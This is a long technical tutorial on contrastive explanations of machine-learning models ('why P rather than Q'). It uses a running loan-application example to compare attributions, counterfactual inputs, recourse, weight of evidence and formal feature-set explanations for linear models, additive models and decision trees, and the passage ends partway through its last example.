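# Computing contrastive explanations of AI models when the alternative is given

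## What is asked when the alternative is fixed

A contrastive explanation of an AI model states why the model produced one output rather than another. People tend to ask for such explanations when an output surprises them, as when a bank's customer expected a loan and was refused, or a doctor expected one diagnosis and the software returned another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, adopts two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The *fact* (P) is the output the model gave, and the *foil* (Q) is the output the asker had in mind instead.

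A loan applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, both in tens of thousands, and has been in her job for 1 year. A model can reject her application, refer it to a human officer or approve it. She asks why the model rejected it rather than approving it, so the fact is *reject* and the foil is *approve*.

An explainer who has to guess the foil can guess wrong. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton reportedly answered that the money was there. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) observes that he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the journalist wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not doing so. How people infer the intended foil from context is still an open question in psychology. The applicant has named hers, so what remains is to decide what counts as an answer and how to compute it.

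### The difference condition

Many causes of an event do not explain why it happened rather than a given alternative. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton shows this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis went to Monash partly because he wanted to be somewhere he had good friends. But he also had good friends at Oxford, so this wish does not explain the choice. He chose Monash over Oxford because Monash had invited him and Oxford had not.

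Lipton (1990) proposed a general rule, the *difference condition*, that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Lewis's proposal was weaker and required only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Suppose both Monash and Oxford had invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass his test, since an invitation to Monash does not cause a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It fails Lipton's rule because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

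So an explanation can be good for one foil and useless for another. For example, the applicant's short employment might explain why the model rejected her rather than approving her, but not why it rejected her rather than referring her.

Lipton left some matters open that a program has to settle. One is what makes something a counterpart. For a model with a fixed list of input features this is easy: the counterpart of an income of 3 is some other income. Harder is what to say when there are several differences, perhaps pulling in opposite directions, and here the computational methods part ways. (Philosophers also dispute whether all scientific explanations are contrastive, a debate that Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews. Nobody needs to settle it to answer a question that comes with its foil.)

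### Miller's structural model

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) turned Lipton's condition into a formal definition. It uses structural causal models, which have a set of variables and a function for each variable the model determines, computing its value from the others. In such a model, a setting of some variables is an *actual cause* of an outcome when three conditions hold: the setting and the outcome both occurred; the outcome would not have occurred with other values for those variables and certain other variables held at their actual values; and no smaller part of the setting meets the first two conditions.

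Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair. The first half is part of an actual cause of the fact. The second half assigns values to the same variables and is part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. Under the difference condition, each variable must have different values in the two halves. The pair must also include as many variables as these requirements permit.

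Miller's example is a toy program that labels arthropods by five features. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The program outputs "unknown" for anything that matches no entry in its table. If someone asks why the program labeled something a bee, all five features are actual causes, because changing any one of them changes the label to "unknown". If they ask why it chose "bee" rather than "fly", the answer contains only two pairs: a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. Miller proves that replacing the fact's values with the foil's values produces the foil. Here both changes are needed, because either one alone gives "unknown".

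These are causes inside the program. Having four wings causes this program to print "bee", even though it isn't what makes an animal a bee. Similarly, an income of 3 can cause a rejection without making anyone a bad debtor.

Miller also distinguishes counterfactual questions from bi-factual ones. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns a single situation in which Q did not happen. A bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two situations that both occurred. The applicant would be asking a bi-factual question if she wanted to know why the model rejected her and approved her neighbour, or why this year's model rejected a file that last year's model approved. To answer a counterfactual question, the program has to construct a situation in which Q would occur, whereas in the bi-factual case that situation is already given.

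In 2021, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions. Later work addresses them for knowledge bases, which are stores of facts and rules. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) defines an answer to why one individual falls under a concept and another does not, and separates what the two individuals share from what differs between them. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) covers that question and also why an individual falls under one concept rather than another, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert.

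### Four kinds of answer

A program can return four different things to the applicant. The numbers below only show the form of each, because the real ones depend on the model.

A typical neural classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible output and picks the output with the highest logit. The *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so, as *Sigsoftmax* (2018) notes, the logits alone are enough to find the most likely label.

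A *contrastive attribution* takes the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil and divides this difference among the input features or internal parts of the model. If the applicant's logit for reject exceeds her logit for approve by 2, the attribution might assign 1.5 to income, 0.8 to her short employment and −0.3 to debt, meaning that her debt counted slightly in her favour. A feature that adds equally to both scores gets zero, much as Lewis's friends did, whereas an attribution of one score alone can still give that feature weight. *CASE* (2025), a method for image classifiers, responds to an earlier finding that many single-score explanations highlight overlapping regions for different classes and so do not show what distinguishes the classes. The contrastive attribution shows the applicant how much each feature weighed in the decision between reject and approve, but not at what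 income the decision would change. The shares also often depend on a reference input, which serves as the zero point for measuring each feature, so choosing a different one can change them.

A *counterfactual input* is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model outputs the foil. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a refused applicant is told that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, define the task as finding the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) to the original x, subject to f(x′) being the desired output. The applicant can act on this explanation, as long as the lender does not replace the model in the meantime. The result depends heavily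 on d, because someone has to decide whether an extra £10,000 in income is a larger change than another year in the job. There may also be several routes to approval, and Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to know.

Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual input explains anything. Verma and colleagues grant that it does not explicitly answer the "why". Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, distinguish contrastive explanations, which justify why the output is not different, from counterfactual ones, which show how it could be changed. Miller complained that most papers on why-not questions stop at the counterfactual and never use the difference between fact and foil. He allowed that the missing step may be trivial for an algorithm, and it does look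 small. Comparing the two inputs and keeping only the features that differ gives a result (an income of 3 rather than 4.5) that has the form of his pairs, though it does not automatically meet his other conditions.

A *set of features* lists features without amounts. It is either a set that, if free to change, allows the outcome to become approve (a CXp), or one that, if held at its present values, guarantees that the outcome is not approve (an AXp). Both are minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make this no longer true. For example, if income and employment form an AXp, no level of debt would get the applicant approved while those two stay as they are. An AXp is a stronger claim than any attribution because it covers every possible value of the remaining features, including some that no real applicant has. But the applicant can't learn from a set of features which values would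 help her or which feature weighed most.

A *pair of matched reasons* gives one reason for P and a parallel one for Q, together with the context they share. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a cat and a dog. "Cannot fly" is true of both, so it is not one of the differences, though the shared context may need it to set cats and dogs apart from crows. The applicant might be told that, for someone with a debt of 2 and 1 year in the job, an income below 4 leads to rejection and an income of 4 or more to approval. This comes closest to what Lipton asked for. Miller insists that printing a full explanation of the rejection beside a full explanation of an approval is not enough, because the asker would have to find the difference herself. The method works only if someone can write the model as logical formulas, and its answer includes no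 weights.

### "Rather than approve" and "rather than anything else"

"Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P rather than anything else?" are the same question when there are only two possible outcomes, but not when there are three or more. *Targeted* methods explain why P rather than Q, and *untargeted* methods explain only why P rather than anything else.

An untargeted search for a counterfactual input stops as soon as the outcome is no longer reject. It might report that an income of 3.5 would have changed the decision, even though that income would only lead to a referral. Every approved input is also one that isn't rejected, so the nearest untargeted counterfactual is never farther away than the nearest targeted one, and it can make approval look closer than it is. The relation is reversed for guarantees, since features that guarantee a rejection also rule out approval, but ruling out approval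 may take fewer features.

Attribution has a further difficulty, in that "anything else" has no logit of its own. The method must boil the rivals down to one number, and *DiffGradCAM* (2025), another image method, considers their mean, their maximum and a smoothed version of the maximum. Anyone who explains the softmax probability of the fact has already made such a choice, perhaps without noticing. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-ran a 2022 study by Wang and Wang which showed that, for most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability amounts to taking the attribution for the fact and subtracting those for all the rivals, each with the weight

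exp(logit of this rival) / sum of exp(logit) over all rivals.

If the logits are 2 for reject, 1 for refer and 0 for approve, the weights are about 0.73 for refer and 0.27 for approve. An explanation of the applicant's "probability of rejection" would therefore mostly contrast rejection with referral, which she did not ask about. The score difference between reject and approve does not involve refer.

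Another approach is to answer for each alternative separately and pool the results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does this for software agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. When the asker leaves the foil unstated, the answer is the union of the explanations for every valid foil. This answer can only grow as alternatives are added. Miller's 2018 survey reports Lipton's view that, in the limiting case, explaining why P rather than not-P means listing all the causes of P. With a fixed foil Q, the explainer doesn't have to list them all. Miller's structural model has a theorem to this effect, which states that the variables in a contrastive cause are those that would make up an ordinary cause if P and Q were the only possible outcomes.

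### What the program can see, and what the search costs

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. With *queries only*, the explainer submits inputs and reads outputs. This works for any model, including one available only through another company's interface, but *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) cautions that computing good counterfactuals efficiently this way can be very difficult. One query can confirm that a proposed input yields the foil, but in general no number of queries can rule out a closer, untried input that also yields it.

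With *gradients*, the explainer can also compute which way to change the input. The gradient of a score gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score rises when that feature increases slightly. Gradients help only when the model's score varies smoothly. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. With the *full structure*, meaning every weight, branch or rule, the explainer can use a solver. A solver is a program that searches for an answer to a formally stated problem and can prove that its answer is the best one or that no answer exists.

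The categories of model access overlap slightly. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) mentions methods that approximate gradients from queries by moving a feature slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. It also notes that research on explanation tends to favour methods that don't need full access, even though full access is the more realistic assumption for explainers (a lender can inspect its own model).

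Even with access to the model, a search can take a long time. The applicant has three features, so there are 8 sets of features to consider, but with fifty features there would be more than 10^15. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If that power is 2, doubling the number of features quadruples the work. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and solvers often finish quickly on problems that arise in practice. Whether the applicant's question can be answered in polynomial time or is NP-hard depends on the kind of model that rejected her.

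## Linear and additive models

Suppose the model that rejected the applicant is linear. A *linear* classifier computes each output's logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With income i and debt d in tens of thousands and e years in the job, let the scores be

reject = −0.5i + 1.0d − 0.2e + 1.0

refer = 0.2i + 0.3d − 0.3e + 0.2

approve = 0.6i − 0.8d + 0.4e − 0.1

The applicant has i = 3, d = 2 and e = 1, so her logits are 1.3 for reject, 1.1 for refer and 0.5 for approve.

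### Subtracting one score from the other

To answer "why reject rather than approve?", the program subtracts the foil's weights from the fact's:

reject − approve = −1.1i + 1.8d − 0.6e + 1.1

This is a linear model with two outcomes. Its output is positive when reject scores higher than approve and negative when it scores lower. The contrastive attribution consists of the model's terms at the applicant's values, which are −3.3 for income, +3.6 for debt, −0.6 for employment and +1.1 for the constant, and add up to 0.8. Computing them takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature, so the computation time is proportional to the number of features.

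Subtraction also removes an ambiguity in the separate scores. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, prove that adding the same function of a feature to every class's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. For example, if we add 1.0i to all three scores above, income's weight for reject goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and anyone who looked only at that score would conclude that a high income leads to rejection. But the model's predictions stay the same, and the income weight in reject − approve is still −1.1.

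The subtraction leaves a second ambiguity, which is the reference point from which each feature is measured. The terms above measure from zero, which makes debt the main reason for the rejection and income a strong factor in the applicant's favour. An income of 3 helps compared with no income, but it may hurt compared with the income of someone the lender approves. To measure from another reference input r, the program multiplies each weight difference by (x − r) instead of x. The table shows the results for two references that the model would approve, with income, debt and years given in that order.

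| | From (0, 0, 0) | From (4, 1.5, 3) | From (5, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject − approve at the reference | +1.1 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Income | −3.3 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Debt | +3.6 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Years in the job | −0.6 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Reject − approve for the applicant | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Every column is calculated correctly for the same model and the same person. In the middle column, employment becomes the largest term and all three features count towards rejection. In the last column, debt counts in her favour because the reference applicant owes more than she does. For a contrastive question, a reference whose outcome is the foil seems the better choice, because it supplies the counterpart values that Lipton's difference condition requires. Many approved applicants could still serve as the reference, so the attribution means little unless the reference is reported with it.

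### The nearest approved input

Finding a counterfactual input requires a distance measure but no reference. The inputs at which reject and approve have equal scores form a plane. Under Euclidean distance, the shortest path to that plane is perpendicular to it, parallel to the vector of weight differences w = (−1.1, 1.8, −0.6). A step of length t in the direction −w lowers the score difference by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so closing the difference of 0.8 takes a step of length 0.8 / 2.193 ≈ 0.365. This *projection* takes the applicant to an income of 3.18, a debt of 1.70 and 1.10 years in the job.

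At that point reject and approve both score 0.89, but refer scores 1.02. The model would refer her. The calculation ignored refer, as the attribution rightly does, but an input gets the foil only if the foil beats every rival. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* accordingly imposes one linear inequality per rival class. For the applicant the missing one comes from

refer − approve = −0.4i + 1.1d − 0.7e + 0.3

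which is 0.6 at her values. The length of this weight vector is 1.364, so approve catches up with refer at a distance of 0.6 / 1.364 ≈ 0.44, at an income of 3.13, a debt of 1.65 and 1.23 years. Reject has already fallen behind there, with 0.84 against 0.95 for the other two. No approved input is closer, because each of them has to beat refer. (The point itself is a tie, which any further step in the same direction breaks.) She would need about 1,300 more in income, 3,500 less debt and nearly three more months in her job.

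The same thing happens if only her debt can change. A cut of 0.29 moves her from reject to refer, and it takes a cut of 0.55 to reach approve. If only employment can change, she goes straight from reject to approve after another 1.33 years, because extra years lower the score for refer faster than the score for reject. The last class that approve has to outscore therefore depends on which features can change.

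This mistake cannot show up in a test with two outputs. *CounterNet* (2021), which trains a single network to produce both a prediction and a counterfactual input, reports that earlier researchers evaluated their methods mainly on two-class problems.

With more classes, the nearest point may lie where several boundaries meet, and projecting onto a single boundary then won't find it. Finding the point is a convex quadratic program for the Euclidean distance and a linear program for the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes. Solvers handle both efficiently. The shortest Euclidean step never moves in a direction that leaves all the score differences unchanged, so the number of features matters less than one might expect. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) uses this kind of structure to reduce a closely related problem from one unknown per feature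 to one per class. With two classes, that problem has a closed-form solution, which ran about 100 times faster than the iterative method in the paper's tests.

Under the Manhattan distance, the applicant's nearest approved input changes only her debt, by 0.55, because a unit of debt closes more of the gap to refer than a unit of any other feature. Expressing debt in thousands would move the nearest point but would not change the attribution. A common remedy for this dependence on units is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the training values from their median. This requires the training data as well as the model.

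### Changes a person can make

A projection can produce changes that are fractional or impossible, such as 0.23 of a year in the job, half a credit card or a younger applicant. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that she can alter. It computes recourse for linear classifiers with two outcomes using an *integer program*, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

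For each alterable feature, someone lists the permitted changes and assigns each a penalty. A binary variable marks whether the plan uses that change, and the plan can use at most one change per feature. One linear constraint requires the chosen changes to raise the score enough to flip the decision, and the solver minimises the total penalty. With three outputs, as in the applicant's case, there would be two such constraints, requiring her plan to gain at least 0.8 on reject and at least 0.6 on refer.

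Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general, but in the experiments of Ustun and colleagues a commercial solver solved each one in under 0.1 seconds. It returned either an optimal plan or a proof that none existed. Suppose the applicant cannot change her debt or time in the job and can add at most 10,000 to her income. With an income of 4, her scores are 0.8 for reject, 1.3 for refer and 1.1 for approve. She can move from reject to refer, but the solver would prove that she cannot reach approve.

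Ustun and colleagues also used the program to audit whole models. On credit data for 30,000 people, they trained logistic regressions with increasing penalties on the size of the weights, which drive more weights to zero. The penalties hardly affected the error rate, but larger ones left fewer people with any recourse. Among those who had it, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39, meaning the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles of the population instead of 20. The others lacked recourse because of a feature recording whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. In an experiment on other data, the median cost for young adults was 0.66 under a model trained without anyone under 35, and 0.14 under one trained on everybody.

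A plan of this kind is a route to approval, and Ustun and colleagues do not offer it as the reason for the rejection. An applicant who follows the plan exactly can still be rejected if some other feature changes in the meantime.

### Curves instead of weights

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces each product of weight and value with a curve. The score for reject becomes f₁(i) + f₂(d) + f₃(e) plus a constant. Training determines the shape of each curve, so a second year in the job can matter more than an eleventh. As before, the program computes the contrastive attribution one feature at a time, by taking the difference between the fact's curve and the foil's curve at the applicant's value.

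Additive models have another form of the reference problem. Raising the income curve by 1 and lowering the debt curve by 1 changes no score, so the modeler has to fix the curves' heights by convention. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes models in which each curve is shifted so that its average is zero. In a linear model, this amounts to using the average applicant as the reference.

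Zhang and colleagues give an example of how people misread such contrasts. They trained a GAM on all births in the United States in 2011, with twelve classes: alive, the ten leading causes of death, and other causes. The usual display subtracts the score for "alive" from each of the others, which makes "alive" the foil throughout. All eleven curves fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. When the researchers adjusted the curves to follow each class's own probability, the smallest babies had a *lower* predicted risk of dying in an accident. The two displays are compatible because low birthweight reduces the chance of survival even more than it reduces the risk of accidental death.

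The loan model contains a similar case. Income has a weight of −0.4 in refer − approve, so it counts against referral when approval is the foil. Yet a small increase in income would make the applicant's referral more probable, mostly by making rejection less probable. A contrastive term describes how a feature shifts the balance between two outputs, and its sign does not determine whether the probability of either output rises or falls.

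Finding the nearest counterfactual is harder for a generalized additive model (GAM) than for a linear model, since a feature's curve can rise and then fall. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) uses a popular kind of GAM that stores its curves as steps. Each feature has a limited number of intervals, each with a constant score, so the search can be written exactly as an integer linear program with one 0-or-1 variable per interval. Terms that depend on two features jointly need extra variables. When the given foil is one of several classes, the constraint requires it to have the largest score. On data with 120 features and ten pairwise terms, the program had about 3,600 variables, and a web browser on a laptop solved it in 0.5 to 3 seconds. The user can mark a feature as easy, hard or impossible to change, which rescales the penalty for changing it or removes its variables.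 Participants in a 41-person study preferred plans adapted to them in this way over generic ones.

### Weight of evidence

A different tradition starts from probabilities. The *weight of evidence* of an input x for P against Q is the logarithm of how much more probable x is under P than under Q. Bayes' rule connects it to the model's prediction:

log [P(fact | x) / P(foil | x)] = log [P(fact) / P(foil)] + log [P(x | fact) / P(x | foil)]

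In a softmax model, the left side is exactly the score difference. The applicant's 0.8 means that the model assigns rejection e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times the probability of approval. The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which reflect how common the two outcomes are without regard to the applicant's file, and the second is the weight of evidence.

A *naive Bayes* classifier assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the weight of evidence then splits into one term per feature. If 30% of rejected applicants but only 10% of approved ones have spent a year or less in their job, then short employment contributes log 3 ≈ 1.1 towards rejection. This calculation requires no reference input. A feature contributes zero when its value is equally likely under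 both outcomes.

Naive Bayes makes it easy to attribute an output to features, but not to find a counterfactual. When the features are normally distributed with variances that differ between classes, the boundaries between outputs are curved, and the region that yields the foil need not be convex. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) notes that such quadratic problems are NP-hard in general and uses approximate solvers. With only two classes, an equivalent convex problem gives the exact answer.

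Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the total of a logistic regression's terms, minus the prior log odds, is a weight of evidence, but that reading each feature's term the same way requires assuming that the features are conditionally independent. The constant must also equal the prior log odds. For the applicant's model, a constant of 1.1 would imply about three rejections for every approval, which someone can check against the lender's records. If the records show a different ratio, −3.3, +3.6 and −0.6 still correctly break down the score difference, but they are not weights of evidence.

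Even specialists find these quantities difficult. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested a weight-of-evidence tool with ten machine-learning practitioners. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and two later gave wrong answers after confusing negative evidence with a negative feature value. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these errors are, but loan applicants would presumably make them at least as often.

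### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the terms still add up to the score difference, but one can infer less from any single term. Suppose the lender's file held both yearly and monthly income, rescaled so that the two columns are identical. A model could put the whole weight of −1.1 on the first column, or −0.55 on each, or −3 on one and +1.9 on the other. All three give every real applicant the same score, but in the third, one of the income columns appears to count against her. As *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* points out, training constrains only the sum of the terms, so equally accurate models can explain the same decision very differently. Real features are rarely exact copies, but the more similar they are, the less the data determine how the weight is shared. Adding up the terms of closely related features gives a more stable figure than reading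 each one alone.

Dependence between features also causes trouble for weights of evidence. Suppose low income and short employment are each three times as common among rejected applicants as among approved ones. If the two are independent within each class, together they contribute log 9 ≈ 2.2. If they always occur together, the correct total is log 3 ≈ 1.1, but naive Bayes still gives 2.2 because it counts the same evidence twice. The exact calculation avoids this by conditioning each feature on those before it. The individual weights then depend on the order, because whichever of the two features comes first gets the whole 1.1 and the other gets zero.

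The projection that produces a counterfactual input also changes each feature as if the others could stay fixed. It may arrive at a combination of values that hardly any applicant has, where no training data were available to test the model's scores. Extra constraints can limit the search to plausible combinations, but the explainer needs a causal model to tell the applicant whether changing one feature would change another.

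## Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree has no weights to subtract. It applies a series of tests to the input, each comparing a feature with a threshold, and the results lead along one path to a *leaf*, which holds the output. Suppose the lender replaces its linear model with this tree:

- If debt is at most 1.5, an income of at most 2.5 leads to refer and a higher income to approve.
- If debt is above 1.5, an income above 5 leads to approve. With a lower income, up to 4 years in the job leads to reject and more than 4 years to refer.

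The applicant still has an income of 3, a debt of 2 and 1 year in the job, and this tree rejects her too.

### Searching the leaves

To find the nearest approved input, a program lists the leaves labelled approve, computes the smallest change to the input that satisfies every test on the path to each one, and keeps the smallest of these changes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that this method is exact. Every input ends up in exactly one leaf, so the nearest approved input must be in one of the approve leaves and must be the nearest input in that leaf.

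The work within a leaf is easy when each test involves one feature. The path then sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature (possibly infinite), so the leaf is a box. If the distance is a sum of separate penalties for each feature, the program can treat the features one at a time. A feature inside its limits stays where it is, and a feature outside them moves to the nearest limit. For the applicant this gives:

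| Leaf | Output | Features she must change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ≤ 1.5, income ≤ 2.5 | refer | debt, income | −0.5 each |
| Debt ≤ 1.5, income > 2.5 | approve | debt | −0.5 |
| Debt > 1.5, income > 5 | approve | income | just over +2 |
| Debt > 1.5, income ≤ 5, years ≤ 4 | reject | none | none |
| Debt > 1.5, income ≤ 5, years > 4 | refer | years | just over +3 |

If a unit of debt counts as much as a unit of income, the nearest approved input has 5,000 less debt. If she finds debt five times as hard to change as income, the distance is 2.5 for the debt cut and 2 for the raise, so the nearest approved input is the one with the raise.

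The search takes at most one adjustment per feature in each leaf, plus the time to read the paths. With 1,000 leaves and 50 features, that is at most 50,000 adjustments. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of features, even though the space of possible inputs is infinite. Restrictions on single features do not increase the running time. To rule out a change in debt, for instance, the program sets both limits for debt to 2 and discards any leaf that this makes unreachable. It can also return the best input from every approve leaf, which gives the applicant several options.

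Not all other algorithms for trees have this guarantee. Tolomei and colleagues claimed that their earlier method was optimal for a single tree, but in Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's experiments it was not. Searching only the leaves close to the present one in the tree can miss the best one. For the applicant, the closest leaf is the refer leaf next to hers, while the approve leaf that requires the least change is on the other side of the first test. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), which describes a conversational explainer called Glass-Box, notes that leaves far apart in a tree may still differ in only one feature that matters, and uses a distance based on the tests themselves.

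In an *oblique* tree, each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The leaves then have slanted sides, so the search can no longer treat features separately and has to solve a small linear or quadratic program for each leaf. The search is still exact, and oblique trees tend to have few leaves.

Sometimes no leaf outputs the foil. This happens mostly with regression trees, which output numbers. A tree with five leaves can output at most five different numbers, and the one the user asks for may not be among them. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* suggests accepting any output within an interval.

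### Sets of features that allow or rule out the foil

The third column of the table is the starting point for CXps and AXps, which *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) formally defines. Here v is the applicant's input, κ(x) is the model's output on an input x, and T is the set of outputs that would count as a different outcome. T contains every output except the fact if the question is untargeted, and only the foil if it is targeted.

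- A set of features Y is a *weak CXp* if **some** input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has κ(x) in T.
- A set of features X is a *weak AXp* if **every** input x that agrees with v on the features in X has κ(x) outside T.

A CXp is a minimal weak CXp, and an AXp is a minimal weak AXp. (The abbreviations stand for contrastive and abductive explanation.)

The program can read the CXps off a tree by collecting, for each leaf with an output in T, the features whose values lie outside the leaf's limits, and then discarding any set that contains another. The untargeted CXps for the applicant are {debt}, {income} and {years}, because changing any one of the three can get her out of the reject leaf. If the foil is approve, only {debt} and {income} remain. Each leaf contributes at most one set, so there can't be more CXps than leaves. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021)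 proves that, for trees with yes-or-no features, all the CXps can be computed in polynomial time, and contrasts this with AXps, for which no such result holds.

Computing the untargeted CXps and keeping those that can lead to the foil can miss some targeted CXps. If the applicant asks why the tree did not *refer* her, the CXps are {years} and {debt, income}. The untargeted list does not include {debt, income} because changing debt alone already changes the outcome, though to approve.

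AXps and CXps determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa, building on a result that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 about diagnosing faulty systems. The argument takes a few lines:

1. X is a weak AXp exactly when the features outside X do not form a weak CXp. Both statements mean that no input agreeing with v on X has an output in T.
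2. Suppose X misses some CXp. Then that CXp lies entirely outside X, so the features outside X form a weak CXp, and X is not a weak AXp.
3. Suppose instead that X is not a weak AXp. Then the features outside X form a weak CXp. This contains a CXp, which X misses.
4. So the weak AXps are exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal ones. Swapping the two notions proves the other direction.

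A set that hits {debt}, {income} and {years} must contain all three features, so rejection is guaranteed only if everything in the applicant's file stays fixed. A set that only has to hit {debt} and {income} needs just those two features. If her debt stays at 2 and her income at 3, she will be rejected however long she has been employed.

Ignatiev and colleagues state their theorem only for untargeted CXps, where an AXp guarantees the fact. But the proof doesn't depend on what is in T, so it also covers targeted CXps, as long as the AXps are the sets that rule out the foil. The relation can fail if AXps that guarantee the fact are paired with targeted CXps. For example, {debt, income, years} guarantees a rejection but is not a *minimal* hitting set of {debt} and {income}.

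A feature therefore belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Years in the job appears in no CXp for approve, so it is irrelevant to why the tree did not approve her, but a list of the tests on the path to her leaf would include it. Paths can also contain tests that are not needed to answer any question. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses the function that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. In one tree for this function, the path for the input (1, 0, 1, 1) has four tests, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 already guarantee an output of 1.

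When the program can't list the leaves, it can find a targeted CXp by fixing features one at a time. It starts with every feature free and fixes each in turn at its present value, undoing the step if the foil becomes unreachable. If it fixes the applicant's debt first, approve is still reachable through a higher income, so debt stays fixed. Fixing income as well would rule out approve, so income stays free. Fixing her years in the job leaves approve reachable, so that stays fixed too. The result is {income}, whereas fixing income first would have given {debt}. Each answer takes one reachability check per feature, but the answer depends on the order of the features.

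A single CXp or AXp may therefore give an arbitrary impression of which features mattered. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, instead report the share of all AXps that contain each feature. If the applicant's foil is refer, the AXps are {years, debt} and {years, income}, so years gets 1, and debt and income get 0.5 each. These shares don't measure how far a feature would have to move.

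Another limitation of a CXp is that it only guarantees that *some* change to its features leads to the foil while all other features stay the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds the new values and a *support*, a set of features that must keep their present values to guarantee the foil. The remaining features may vary. If the applicant cuts her debt to 1.5, the support is {income}, because the tree would only refer her if her income fell to 2.5 or less. Raising her income above 5 is a larger change but a safer one, because the tree then approves her whatever her debt and years in the job, so the support is empty. To compute the support, the program takes the approved input and looks for an AXp of that input that contains the changed features. The other features in this AXp are the support.

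### Matched reasons as formulas

To compute a pair of matched reasons, Geibinger and colleagues start from two formulas, with φ true for exactly the inputs that give the fact and ψ for those that give the foil. On a tree, each test becomes a proposition such as "debt is at most 1.5", and each output's formula joins the paths to its leaves with "or". If S describes the applicant, the answer is a triple (θ, θ′, χ) that satisfies

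S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ

θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ

Here A ⊨ B means that B is true whenever A is, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So θ is true of the applicant and, together with the shared context χ, guarantees the fact. θ′ together with χ guarantees the foil, and it must be possible for both to be true at once, since a contradiction would guarantee anything. Among such triples, the program picks one that contains the fewest propositions in total, counting repeats, and breaks ties in favour of the longest χ. Shared content therefore goes into χ, where it counts once instead of twice.

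For the applicant, the result is

- θ: income is at most 5
- θ′: income is above 5
- χ: debt is above 1.5 and years in the job are at most 4

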